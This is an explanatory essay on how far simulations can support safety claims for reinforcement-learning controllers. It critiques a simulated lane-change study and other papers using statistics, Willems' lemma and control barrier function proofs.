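# Simulation as evidence for the safety of reinforcement learning controllers

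## Safe reinforcement learning controllers and the claims made for them

Safe reinforcement learning, a field between machine learning and control engineering, studies controllers that learn a task by trial and error and must also respect stated safety constraints, such as keeping a car in its lane or a drone clear of walls. Papers in the field often state a safety guarantee and then show a simulation in which the controller keeps to it. The simulation's value as evidence depends on how the simulator represents the real machine and on which of several different meanings "safe" has in the guarantee.

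### The controller, the loop and the simulator

A controller is the rule that turns a system's measurements into actions. In a car that steers itself, sensors measure the car's position in its lane and its heading, and the controller turns those numbers into a steering angle. The car moves, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action changes the next measurement. A slightly wrong steering angle does little harm by itself, but it changes where the car is when the controller next acts, and over a few seconds the errors may cancel or grow. A safety claim therefore has to cover the system's whole path over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a safety property as the requirement that a certain bad event does not occur anywhere along that path. The survey adds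 that the property usually covers the surroundings as well as the machine, since a rule against hitting pedestrians is partly about what pedestrians do.

In classical control engineering a person works out the rule from equations of the system. In reinforcement learning a program finds it. The designer writes a reward, a number that the system earns at each step (high for progress along the road, say, and low for jerky steering), and the controller starts out acting more or less at random. After each batch of attempts the program adjusts the controller's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The target, in the notation of Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is the expected total reward

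$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the controller (the literature says "policy"), $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nothing in this target forbids an unsafe action. At most, such an action costs some reward, and the controller may learn that the price is worth paying.

Reinforcement learning takes many attempts, and the early ones are bad, so training usually happens in a simulator. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that physics-based simulation has played an important part in the recent progress of reinforcement learning, and that transfer to real systems is a research area in itself. Gu and colleagues (2022) wrote that most applications were only simulations and took no account of safety. Work on hardware has since become easier to find. For example,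 *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers deployment on humanoid and flying robots.

A simulator is a set of equations that a computer steps through in time. Brunke and colleagues write the general form as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the system at step $k$, $u_k$ is the controller's action and $w_k$ is a disturbance, anything that pushes the system around without the controller's consent. For a car in a lane, a very simple version has two lines:

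$$\psi_{k+1} = \psi_k + \frac{v}{L}\,u_k\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + v\,\psi_k\,\Delta t + w_k.$$

The car's centre is $y$ metres to the side of the lane's centre, and the car points $\psi$ radians away from the lane's direction. The steering angle is $u$. The speed $v$ and the distance $L$ between the axles are parameters, $w$ is a gust of wind, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. At 20 metres per second, a car pointing 0.01 radians away from the lane's direction drifts one centimetre sideways in each 0.05-second step.

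In this simulator, such a controller would learn only in a world where the tyres always grip, the steering responds instantly, and the speed never changes. A more detailed simulator models tyre slip, steering delay and changes in speed, but it also has more parameters that somebody has to measure or guess. Simulators also calculate the vehicle's state only at each time step, so the results miss any excursion that begins and ends between two steps.

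To simulate a case, the experimenter sets whatever the equations leave open: the starting state, the parameters, the disturbances and the duration. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls the description of these settings a scenario, and each execution of a scenario is a run.

### The safe set and the safety margin

The safe set is the collection of states the system is allowed to be in. Suppose the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.8 metres. The car is inside its lane as long as its centre is within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre, so

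$$S = \{x : |y| \le 0.9\}.$$

The safety margin of a run is the smallest distance to the edge of that set at any time during the run:

$$m = \min_t \,(0.9 - |y_t|).$$

If the car drifts at most 0.6 metres from the centre, the margin is 0.3 metres. If it drifts 1.1 metres, the margin is −0.2 metres, and a negative margin is a violation. Corso and colleagues call the general version of this quantity "robustness". Unlike a pass or fail result, it distinguishes a comfortable run from a near miss. Safe sets can have more complicated shapes than a lane. In one of the survey's examples, aircraft must always be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically, so 400 feet of horizontal distance is acceptable if one aircraft is at least 100 feet above the other.

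A system that is inside the safe set now may be unable to stay there. For example, a car 0.85 metres from the centre and pointing outward may leave the lane whatever the controller does. Much of the theory of safe control addresses this problem with control barrier functions (functions of the state that give a condition actions must meet to keep the system inside the set) and safety filters (components that replace a learned controller's unsafe actions).

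### Three forms of safety claim

The strictest claim is that the constraint always holds, meaning that the system stays in $S$ at every step, from every starting state and under every disturbance the claim covers. Equivalently, $m \ge 0$ in every possible run.

A more modest claim allows failures and bounds how often they happen:

$$\Pr(x_t \in S \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

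With $\delta = 0.01$, an average of at most one run in a hundred may leave the lane under the conditions the controller is designed for.

The remaining form bounds an average. The designer attaches a cost $c$ to each step, for example 1 if the car is outside the lane and 0 if it is inside, and sets a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c(x_t, u_t)\right] \le d.$$

Maximising reward under such a budget is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a task in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance. Gu and colleagues describe the constrained version as a common model for safe reinforcement learning. Brunke and colleagues put it on the lowest of their three levels of safety, where the method encourages the system to respect the constraint. At the second level the constraint holds with a specified probability, and at the third it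 always holds. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still divides safety this way, into expected, probabilistic and state-by-state quantities.

The budget can hide a lot. Take runs of 100 steps and a budget of one unsafe step per run. All of these controllers meet it exactly:

| Behaviour of the controller | Average unsafe steps per run | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lane for one step in every run | 1 | 100% |
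| Has a 1% chance of being outside the lane at each step, independently | 1 | 63% |
| Is outside the lane throughout 1% of runs and never in the rest | 1 | 1% |

Neither the average nor the probability measures how bad a violation is, which is a good reason to report margins as well. A controller that crosses the line for one step in every run fails any useful probabilistic claim, but it may be fairly harmless if a step lasts 0.05 seconds and the car strays by a centimetre. A controller that spends one run in a hundred entirely off the road is more likely to kill somebody, yet it meets the probabilistic claim at $\delta = 0.01$.

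The probabilistic form of the constraint can also be misread, because Brunke and colleagues write it separately for each time step. A 99% chance of being safe at each step is compatible with a violation in 63% of 100-step runs, or even in all of them if every run has one unsafe step at a random moment. A reader who sees "safe with probability 99%" needs to know whether the probability is per step or per run.

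*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show the weakness of limiting only average damage. At each step the controller can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, after which there is no more reward or damage. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best controller does exactly 5 in every episode. If only the average must stay within 5, the best controller goes left with a fixed probability of 5/6 at each step, so damage varies widely between episodes and exceeds 5 units in about a third of them.

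Some quantities do suit a limit on their running total. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below what the battery holds until it reaches a charger. Limiting the average total is still wrong, because a car that uses one full battery per trip on average will strand its driver on many trips. The driver wants the total to stay under the limit with probability 1, a constraint that *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls almost sure.

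A small enough budget does yield a probabilistic claim. If the expected number of unsafe steps in a run is at most $\delta$, then the chance of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$, because every run with a violation adds at least one to the count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds this into the cost function by spreading $\delta$ evenly over the $T+1$ steps of a run. (With $\gamma$ below 1, the result holds only approximately unless the designer tightens the budget slightly.) For $\delta = 0.01$, the budget is 0.01 unsafe steps per run, a hundred times stricter than the one in the table. The paper states that the implication goes only one way. A controller can therefore satisfy the probabilistic claim and still exceed the budget. For example, a controller that is outside the lane throughout 0.5% of 100-step runs is safe in the other 99.5%, but it averages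 half an unsafe step per run, fifty times the budget.

### Verification and validation

A safety claim of any form raises two separate questions. Verification is checking whether the controller meets its specification, and validation is checking whether the specification and the model are right for the real use. NASA's *IV&V Overview* gives the standard mnemonic, "building the product right" for verification and "building the right product" for validation. For the car, checking that $|y|$ never exceeds 0.9 metres in the equations above is verification. Validation includes checking whether staying in the lane is enough when a lorry has stopped in it, and whether a real car on a wet road moves even roughly as the equations predict.

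A simulator also needs validation, which NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* defines in terms of how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. The standard also defines a domain of validation, the region of inputs in which the model's responses compare well with reference data. For example, comparing a driving simulator only with a car on dry asphalt does not show that the simulator is accurate on ice.

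Researchers use "validation" more loosely in practice. Corso and colleagues apply it to the testing of full-scale prototypes in simulated environments, so in their sense simulation alone can validate a system. But they require the tester either to explore the possible disturbances adequately and find no failure, or to show that the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold.

Control papers often use "validate" in a much weaker sense, roughly to mean "illustrate". *Assured Learning-enabled Autonomy* (Mustafa, Mazouchi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a controller with a supervising layer that changes the reward function when it predicts a safety violation. The abstract ends with a simulation example "to validate the effectiveness of the proposed approach". Yet the claim in the same abstract is about satisfying safety constraints across a "variety of circumstances", and the paper defines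 a feasible controller in the strictest form, requiring the specification to hold at all times from every starting state in a safe set. One example can show what such a controller does, but it can't validate the controller in either NASA's sense or that of Corso and colleagues.

### Where "assured autonomy" comes from

Mustafa and colleagues list "Assured Autonomy" among their index terms. NASA was using the phrase some years earlier. Belcastro (2014) used a longer version at a transport workshop, in *Safety-Assured Autonomy Technologies for Future Air Transportation*. Waggoner (2015), the director of a NASA aviation programme, told a committee of the US House of Representatives about "Assured Autonomy for Aviation Transformation", one of the agency's six aeronautics research thrusts.

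In August 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave the name to a programme of its own. Its briefing for prospective applicants quoted a 2015 Pentagon report's view that testing all possible states and inputs of an autonomous system was becoming unachievable. In its announcement, DARPA (2017) said that it could take millions of physical trials, and perhaps decades, to show by trials alone that an autonomous system is as safe as a human-operated one, and that simulation offered "very little confidence" about rare, severe events. The announcement includes no calculation to support this judgement of simulation, so the judgement is better read as the agency's reason for funding the work than as a finding.

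The programme aimed for what DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page calls continual assurance, in which engineers establish safety provisionally at the design stage, then monitor and re-evaluate it in operation as the system and its environment change. The page lists reinforcement learning of control policies among the methods it covers. According to DARPA (2020), the first phase had ended by January 2020 after 18 months of research, with demonstrations on air, land and underwater vehicles.

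The term "assured autonomy" has never had a single meaning. Rouff and Watkins (2022), in *Assured Autonomy Survey*, note that for software engineers assurance concerns correct operation, while in cybersecurity it concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) describes assurance as justified confidence that a system has the properties it needs, and an assurance case (a safety case, when the property is safety) as the structured argument for that confidence. For a learned controller, the useful meaning is autonomy whose safety claims rest on evidence that holds across the stated operating conditions.

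### What a complete claim has to state

The word "stated" matters in that definition. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of workshops on the subject, conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that it must therefore say explicitly what it does and does not guarantee. For the car, a claim that does so might read like this (the numbers are invented):

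> On dry motorways, at 60 to 110 km/h and in crosswinds of up to 10 metres per second, this car with this version of the controller has at least a 99.9% probability of keeping its centre within 0.9 metres of the lane's centre throughout a 60-second run. The 99.9% is a 95% confidence bound from test runs. It depends on those runs being a fair sample of such roads and winds, and on the test equipment having measured the car's position correctly.

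The first part of a safety claim is the system, including the version of the controller, because retraining produces a different one. The second is the operating conditions, because staying safe in 99.9% of runs on a calm day is a different claim from doing so in a gale. The third is the property, which consists of a safe set and the length of time the system must stay in it. The fourth is the probability, which sets how often the property may fail.

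The 99.9% is a bound on the probability that the car satisfies the constraint, while the 95% is the confidence level of the statistical procedure that produced the bound. If engineers repeated the whole exercise many times on new data, the procedure would give a correct bound at least 95% of the time. A mathematical proof that the constraint always holds needs no confidence level because it involves no sampling, and the probability it establishes is 1.

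No method removes the need for assumptions. Brunke and colleagues point out that formal guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that the designer has put into the problem statement. For example, a proof that assumes gusts of at most 10 metres per second does not cover a gust of 12.

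## One simulated case: a lane change examined in detail

Mustafa and colleagues offer a single example for their broad safety claim, a simulated lane change small enough to check by hand. Their abstract also claims that a controller with a fixed reward cannot guarantee safety in every circumstance. They kept both claims when they published the work in the *International Journal of Adaptive Control and Signal Processing* in September 2021.

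### The learner and the monitor

The framework has two layers. The lower layer is an ordinary reinforcement learner that takes no account of the safety constraints. It looks for the controller with the lowest total cost, where cost is a reward with its sign reversed. At each moment the cost is

$$(x - r)^\top Q\,(x - r) + u^\top R\,u.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the car, $r$ is the setpoint (the state it should be in) and $u$ is the steering angle. In this example the formula is a weighted sum of squares. The four numbers in $Q$ weight the errors in the four state variables, and $R$ weights the steering. The learning algorithm works without the car's equations. The car drives for a while under a controller that is already stable, with random variation added to the steering. The algorithm records the result and reuses the recording to compute the best controller for any weights it receives.

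The upper layer, which the paper calls metacognitive, monitors safety and retunes the weights. It gives every state a "fitness" score, which adds up how close the car will come to violating a constraint from that state onward. Lower scores are better, and a violation makes the score infinite. A Gaussian process (a statistical method that fits a function to data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction) learns the score from driving data.

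The predicted scores agree with what the monitor observes until the car's behaviour changes, for example because the road turns icy. When the accumulated disagreement passes a threshold and the current score no longer resembles any in a library of scores that the designer considers safe, the upper layer searches for new weights. These should be as close as possible to the old ones while making the score resemble one in the library again. The upper layer searches by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from a few trials and uses it to choose the next trial. The lower layer then computes a new controller for the new weights.

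The motivation is reasonable, because a car that keeps its usual speed after the road loses grip must either break its safety constraint or fail to follow its target, and a designer can't foresee every such change.

### The test

The simulated car weighs 1,300 kilograms and travels at 16 metres per second, or about 58 km/h. Its equations are linear, $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$, with four state variables: sideways position, heading, slip angle (the angle between where the car points and where it is going) and rate of turn. The safety constraint requires the sideways position to stay within 1 of the setpoint at all times. The setpoint is 1 for the first four seconds and 3 after that. The paper gives no unit for sideways position, but its other quantities suggest metres.

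The text describes three runs. The last row below is a run that would have been useful and that the text does not report.

| Weights | Dynamics | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: $Q = \mathrm{diag}(10, 10, 10, 10)$, $R = 2$ | Unchanged | Baseline; no violation mentioned |
| Fixed: the same | Change at 4 s | The car wavers and leaves the lane |
| Retuned: $Q = \mathrm{diag}(96.11, 1.2, 1, 1.5)$, $R = 1$ | Change at 4 s | The car stays within the constraint |
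| Retuned weights, used from the start | Unchanged, then changed | Not reported |

Multiplying $Q$ and $R$ by the same number changes the value of the objective but not the best controller, so only the ratios between the weights matter. Relative to the weight on steering, the retuning raises the weight on sideways error from 5 to about 96 and lowers the weights on errors in heading, slip and turn rate from 5 to between 1 and 1.5. The new controller therefore corrects the car's position much more aggressively, which is plausible for a car that has started to drift out of its lane.

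### Problems in the printed description

The setpoint is one of two details that make it hard to say exactly what the successful run achieved. The constraint requires a position between 0 and 2 before 4 seconds, and between 2 and 4 from 4 seconds on. Neither range includes 2. No continuous path can satisfy both requirements, because the car would have to be below 2 at every moment before 4 seconds and above 2 at exactly 4 seconds. A car that had followed its setpoint perfectly would be at 1 when the setpoint jumped to 3, and its safety margin would be $1 - 2 = -1$.

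If the constraint is read literally, every possible run violates it, including the successful one. The monitor's fitness score would also be infinite, but the paper reports a predicted score that settles close to zero after retuning. Mustafa and colleagues probably meant a different constraint. They may have used a smoothed setpoint, suspended the constraint during the crossing, or only required the car to stay somewhere on the two-lane road. These are different safety claims. Under the last one, a car could straddle the lane line indefinitely and still count as safe.

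The size of the change in dynamics also seems to be missing. Mustafa and colleagues refer to their table of vehicle parameters for the values, but that table lists the car's mass, inertia, speed, tyre stiffness and axle positions, and a number $\beta = 2$ that is presumably the monitor's threshold. The change enters the equations through a quantity $\Delta v_T$, apparently a change in speed. Without its value, nobody can repeat the run or judge how severe the test was.

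The formula for the change is also odd, because several terms divide by $\Delta v_T$, so a smaller change in speed alters the dynamics more. The matrix entry that governs how quickly slip decays is −8.75 per second at 16 metres per second, and recomputing it for 17 metres per second gives −8.24. Adding the printed change with $\Delta v_T = 1$ instead gives −148.75. Unless the formula is a misprint, the disturbance that pushed the car out of its lane was not an ordinary change of speed.

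The monitor, which has to combine the margins of several constraints into one number, has a smaller error. The printed formula effectively adds the margins, so −1 and 3 would give 2, and a violation would look safe. This is probably a misprint of a standard smooth approximation to the minimum, but we can't tell from a plot of one successful run which version the program used.

These problems leave the sentence "the car stayed within the constraint" with no single definite meaning in the paper, though they don't show that the simulation was wrong. The ambiguity matters a good deal because that sentence is the main evidence.

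### Refuting a general claim and confirming one

If the run with fixed weights is sound, it refutes the claim that these weights keep the car safe in every circumstance. One counterexample is enough, so no statistics are needed, and it doesn't matter that somebody chose the case by hand. The refutation holds only within the model, and a real car might have behaved better or worse.

The abstract's claim covers all fixed reward weights, but the run tests only one set. The obvious alternative is the retuned set, fixed from the start. If $Q = \mathrm{diag}(96.11, 1.2, 1, 1.5)$ and $R = 1$ keep the car in its lane both before and after the change, then in this example the designer could have chosen those weights at the start and had no need of an upper layer. Mustafa and colleagues can fairly reply that designers can't foresee all the changes that would make their weights unsafe. That may well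 be true, but the simulation doesn't test it.

The most important claim for safety is that retuning always suffices, and one success cannot establish it. The same framework might fail if the change came half a second earlier or were twice as large, or if the car started nearer the edge of the lane. A deliberate search over the size and timing of the change would be a much harder test. The third run is some evidence for the claim because it could have refuted it and didn't, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a bad framework was to fail the run.

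The paper's theory doesn't fill this gap, because its Assumption 1 presupposes much of what one would want to know. It assumes that in each circumstance, some weights have a best controller that is feasible in the paper's strict sense, which covers every starting state in some safe set. The framework must still find those weights in time. The car must also be inside that safe set when the new controller takes over, which the assumption doesn't guarantee. Even if Assumption 1 holds, a car already heading for the barrier when the road loses grip could crash.

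The car covers 16 metres every second, so time matters a great deal for safety. The text does not report how long the monitor took to detect the change or how much driving the search for new weights required. It does report that the fitness function was learned offline, so at least part of the monitor's work was finished before the run began.

### What one success is worth as a statistic

A natural reply is that one success is at least some evidence, and it's possible to calculate how much. Let $p$ be the failure probability, the chance that a run drawn at random from the operating conditions violates the constraint. If $n$ runs are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is large this number is small, so a clean record counts against large values of $p$. The usual convention is to reject every $p$ that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of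 the time. The borderline value satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is the zero-failure bound at a confidence level of 95%. For $n = 1$ it gives $p = 0.95$, so one successful random run excludes only failure probabilities above 95%. Useful bounds require hundreds or thousands of runs.

Other calculations give results that are only slightly less pessimistic. A reader who began by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after one successful run, still expect the next run to fail with probability 1/3.

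Even this assumes that the run was chosen at random. If the designer chose it, the calculation doesn't apply, because a designer who wants a successful example can usually find one. If a controller fails in 90% of situations and its designer tries 20 of them at random, the chance of finding at least one success to publish is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Nothing suggests that Mustafa and colleagues did this. They may have chosen a lane change because it is a common test for steering controllers, but that still isn't a random draw from the "variety of circumstances" mentioned in the abstract.

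Tuning has a similar effect. The optimiser found the retuned weights using the same lane change and the same change in dynamics that the paper then uses to show that the weights work. In machine learning terms, this is performance on the training data. It shows that the optimiser can solve the problem it was given, but the paper's claim is about new problems.

A hand-picked case can be stronger evidence than a random one if somebody shows that it is the hardest case in the operating conditions. If stronger gusts are always worse for a particular controller, a success in the strongest gust covers all the weaker ones. The safety claim then depends mostly on the argument about gusts, and the run is the last step. The lane-change paper contains no such argument, and making one would be difficult without stating the size of the change.

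### The best defence of a single case

Researchers who publish single examples generally understand the statistics, and there are better defences of the practice than the one above. The most modest is that an example shows the method can run. A new control method can fail in many ways, such as through a sign error, an optimisation that never finishes, or a numerical step that diverges, and a working simulation rules out the worst of these.

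An example can also show that a theorem is not vacuous, by giving one system that meets its assumptions. If no system could meet them, the guarantee "if the assumptions hold, the car is safe" would be true but worthless. I think ruling this out is the best reason to include an example in a theoretical paper.

The lane change is a single run from one starting state, so it does not show that suitable weights exist in each circumstance, which Assumption 1 requires. If the setpoint is read literally, no path can satisfy the constraint, and the lane change does not even prove that the problem has a solution.

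A more mathematical defence is that one run covers its neighbours. Suppose that the speeds at which two copies of the controlled system move differ by at most $L$ times the distance between their states. $L$ is then a Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, and two runs that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $d\,e^{Lt}$ apart after $t$ seconds. If the observed run keeps a safety margin $m$ for $T$ seconds, a neighbouring run can't reach the edge of the safe set as long as $d\,e^{LT} < m$. One run therefore covers every starting state within a radius of

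$$d = m\,e^{-LT}.$$

With a margin of 0.5, $L = 1$ per second and a run of 4 seconds, the radius is about 0.009. The guarantee covers infinitely many starting states, all within about 9 millimetres of the simulated one if the unit is metres. Covering a range of width 1 in a single state variable would take 55 such runs. Covering the same range in all four variables would take $55^4$ runs, or about nine million, even when distance is defined as the largest of the four differences.

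The steering model in the paper is much less favourable than $L = 1$. Each radian of heading or slip adds 16 metres per second to the car's sideways speed, and no controller can remove this effect because steering changes sideways position only indirectly. If metres and radians count equally in the distance, $L$ is at least $\sqrt{16^2 + 16^2} \approx 22.6$ per second, and the radius after 4 seconds is below $10^{-39}$. Better units would give a larger radius. If the controller were proved to pull neighbouring paths together, the radius need not shrink with time, but most of the evidence for safety would then come from the proof rather than the simulation.

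The upper layer causes a further difficulty because it retunes the weights when a signal crosses a threshold. Two almost identical runs can fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so that only one car gets a new controller. No finite $L$ describes such a jump, so the neighbourhood argument fails for the feature that the example is meant to demonstrate.

### Willems' lemma: when one run determines everything

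A single run can be enough when the system is linear and time-invariant, meaning that its response to a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate responses, whenever the inputs arrive. According to Willems' fundamental lemma, one sufficiently varied trajectory of such a system describes all the trajectories it can produce. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) restates the lemma and extends it to several shorter recordings.

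"Sufficiently varied" has an exact meaning. Take the recorded inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ and make each stretch of $k$ consecutive inputs into a column of a matrix:

$$H_k(u) = \begin{bmatrix} u_0 & u_1 & \cdots & u_{N-k} \\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots \\ u_{k-1} & u_k & \cdots & u_{N-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The input is persistently exciting of order $k$ if no row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the others. A constant steering angle is not persistently exciting of order 2, because it makes all the rows identical. As stated in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the lemma also requires the system to be controllable, meaning that suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. If the system has $n$ state variables and the input is persistently exciting of order $h + n$, then every possible $h$-step trajectory is a weighted sum of $h$-step stretches of the recording.

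For the steering model, $n = 4$. Predicting 4 seconds of driving in steps of 0.05 seconds means $h = 80$, so the input must be exciting of order 84, which takes at least 167 recorded steps, or a little over 8 seconds. If the sensors measure all four state variables exactly, an engineer can instead predict one step at a time and chain the predictions. The input then needs to be exciting only of order 5, which nine varied steering inputs can achieve. In principle, half a second of driving data would be enough to predict the car's response to any steering from any starting state.

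Mustafa and colleagues appeal to the lemma themselves. They propose recording one rich trajectory after a change and using it to predict how the car would behave under other controllers, including unsafe ones, without trying them on the road. This is an attractive idea and a better use of a single run than a demonstration.

The conditions are demanding, however. The results hold exactly only without noise, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) points out. With noise, an input can pass the rank test and still vary too little to be useful, so Berberich, Iannelli and colleagues (2022), in *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications*, measure how exciting an input is rather than only checking whether it passes. If the system is not controllable, the recording is only sure to cover trajectories that start in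 the part of the state space the inputs can reach, according to results cited in *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021).

Real tyres are not linear either, since their grip stops growing once they slip too far. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) extends the lemma to nonlinear systems that become exactly linear when described with additional variables, but a car on a wet road may not have such a description. The change at 4 seconds is another obstacle, because a recording made before it does not describe the system afterwards. Even if the car were linear, the lemma would cover only the car, because adding a monitor that switches controllers makes the combined system nonlinear.

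The lemma is also least useful in simulation, because a rich simulated trajectory identifies the simulator's dynamics, and whoever wrote the simulator already has those equations. To learn about a real car this way, engineers need a rich trajectory from that car.

### The same kind of example in other work

Other papers also use single examples. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* (Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues, 2020) develops a controller for systems whose equations have a known form but unknown parameters, such as the friction in a robot's joints. The method stretches the coordinates so that the edge of the safe set moves to infinity. If the stretched state stays finite, the real state stays inside the safe set.

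Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, with one starting state for each. The first system has two state variables, and both start 0.5 from the edge of the safe set. The second is a robot arm with two links. In both runs the state stays in the safe set and settles towards its target. They also varied six tuning parameters, one at a time and with five values each, which is more than many such papers do. But the tables give each run's total cost, not its safety margin, so they show how tuning affects performance but not how it affects safety.

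Mahmud and colleagues chose the starting guesses and the functions that the learner combines "via trial and error", and they report that the method is sensitive to both. They also warn that the guarantee fails if the model leaves out part of the dynamics. Both simulated systems have exactly the form that the proof assumes, so neither run tests that case. If the proof is correct, it implies that the constraint will hold in both runs, so they mainly check the program. An arm with some unmodelled flexibility would have been a more informative test.

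The theory requires a fallback controller that keeps the system safe until the learner has enough data. In the simulations, the learner had enough after about $10^{-5}$ seconds for the first system and $10^{-6}$ seconds for the arm, and Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the fallback "is not needed in practice". But a physical arm that takes a thousand measurements a second would wait $10^{-3}$ seconds for its second measurement, a thousand times longer than the simulated arm needed to gather enough data, and that measurement would be noisy. The fallback may be unnecessary on a real arm, but these runs are weak evidence for that. To their credit, Mahmud and colleagues linked to their simulation code in the journal version of December 2021, so other researchers can try harder cases.

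A more recent paper, *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), has considerably better evidence. It presents SafeCARL, which learns a correction to an inaccurate model and passes each action through a safety filter. The filter uses a control barrier function and adds an allowance for error based on how wrong the model's recent predictions have been. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 simulated experiments with a quadrotor drone and 100 with a cart balancing a pole, and recorded the lowest value of the barrier function in each.

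| Method | Cart and pole: safe experiments | Quadrotor: safe experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCARL | 100% | 98% |
| The same without the error allowance | 19% | 0% |
| An earlier learning method without the safety filter | 0% | 0% |

Comparing the first two rows shows convincingly that, within these simulations, the barrier function alone is not enough and the error allowance makes a very large difference. The evidence that the failure probability meets its 2% target is weaker. By the formula above, no failures in 100 runs gives an upper bound of 2.95%, which is still above the target, and the quadrotor's two failures in 100 are compatible with a failure probability of about 6%. However, the table counts failures over whole experiments, which is a stricter standard than the 2% per time step in Zhou and colleagues' theory.

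The larger limitation is that, for each system, the paper describes one starting state and one set of model errors, such as a drone that weighs 1.0 when the model assumes 0.8. The 100 experiments repeat this setup with different small random disturbances to the motion and different random choices by the learning algorithm. A figure adds a few other starting positions for the quadrotor. The percentages therefore estimate how reliably the method works in one situation per system, and they give little information about a heavier drone or a stronger wind.

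The comparison is suggestive, though three papers can't show how a whole field has changed. Zhou and colleagues repeat their runs, report margins and remove parts of the method to see which ones matter. The lane-change paper's only check of this kind is its run with fixed weights. The number of distinct situations tested has hardly grown. All three papers rely on simulation alone, and Zhou and colleagues leave tests on physical robots to future work.

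## Proofs of safety and the assumptions they rest on

A simulated run shows what happens from one starting state under one sequence of disturbances. A proof can cover every starting state in the safe set and every disturbance up to a stated size, because it relies on an inequality that holds for all of them. The guarantee depends on the proof's assumptions about the system being correct, and a simulation built on the same assumptions can't test them.

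### A proof that covers infinitely many runs

Consider a cart on a track with a wall at $x = 1$ metre. A motor sets the cart's velocity $u$, and a disturbance $d$, such as a slope or a push, adds to it:

$$x' = u + d.$$

The safe set is $x \le 1$. A control barrier function for this system is $h(x) = 1 - x$, the distance to the wall, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The barrier condition lets this distance shrink, but only at a rate proportional to the distance that remains:

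$$h' \ge -a\,h.$$

The designer chooses the positive number $a$. A cart far from the wall may approach it quickly, and a cart at the wall may not approach it at all. Because $h' = -(u + d)$, the condition is the same as $u + d \le a(1 - x)$. The controller measures $x$ and chooses $u$, but it doesn't know $d$ in advance. If $d$ never exceeds a bound $D$, allowing for the worst case is enough:

$$u \le a(1 - x) - D.$$

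A safety filter compares this limit with each velocity that the learned controller proposes, and reduces any velocity that exceeds it.

The proof that the filter works takes one line. Multiply $h$ by $e^{at}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(h\,e^{at}\right) = (h' + a\,h)\,e^{at} \ge 0.$$

A quantity whose rate of change is never negative can't fall, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-at}$. A cart that starts on the safe side of the wall therefore stays there. The argument doesn't depend on where on that side the cart starts, how $d$ varies over time, or what the learned controller proposes. The proposals could come from a badly trained neural network or a random number generator. Safety filters are attractive mainly because engineers can prove something about a short formula without analysing the network.

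Now let $a = 1$ and $D = 0.2$, and suppose that the learned controller always wants to go right as fast as the filter allows. The filter is then active throughout, and the cart obeys $x' = (1 - x) - 0.2 + d$. Under a constant disturbance it settles at

$$x = 1 + \frac{d - D}{a}.$$

With no disturbance, the cart stops at 0.8. With $d = 0.2$, it approaches the wall but never passes it, as the proof requires. With $d = 0.5$, it would settle at 1.3, a safety margin of −0.3, if the wall did not physically stop it. Starting from 0, the cart reaches the wall's position after about 1.5 seconds, even though the filter is working as designed.

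### Why a simulation can share the mistake

Suppose a researcher validates this filter by simulation. The theorem assumes disturbances of at most 0.2, so the researcher draws $d$ at random between −0.2 and 0.2. Every run is safe, and a million more would be too. The results would be the same even if the real cart met disturbances of 0.5 every day, so they give no evidence about whether the assumption holds for the real cart.

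Such simulations do test the code. If the programmer adds $D$ instead of subtracting it, the filter limits $u$ to $1.2 - x$ and the cart drifts to 1.2 even with no disturbance, which the first run would reveal. A simulation could also expose a mistake in the algebra of the proof. These are good reasons to run one, but it doesn't show whether the theorem applies to the real cart. The simulated robot arm of Mahmud and colleagues was a test of this kind.

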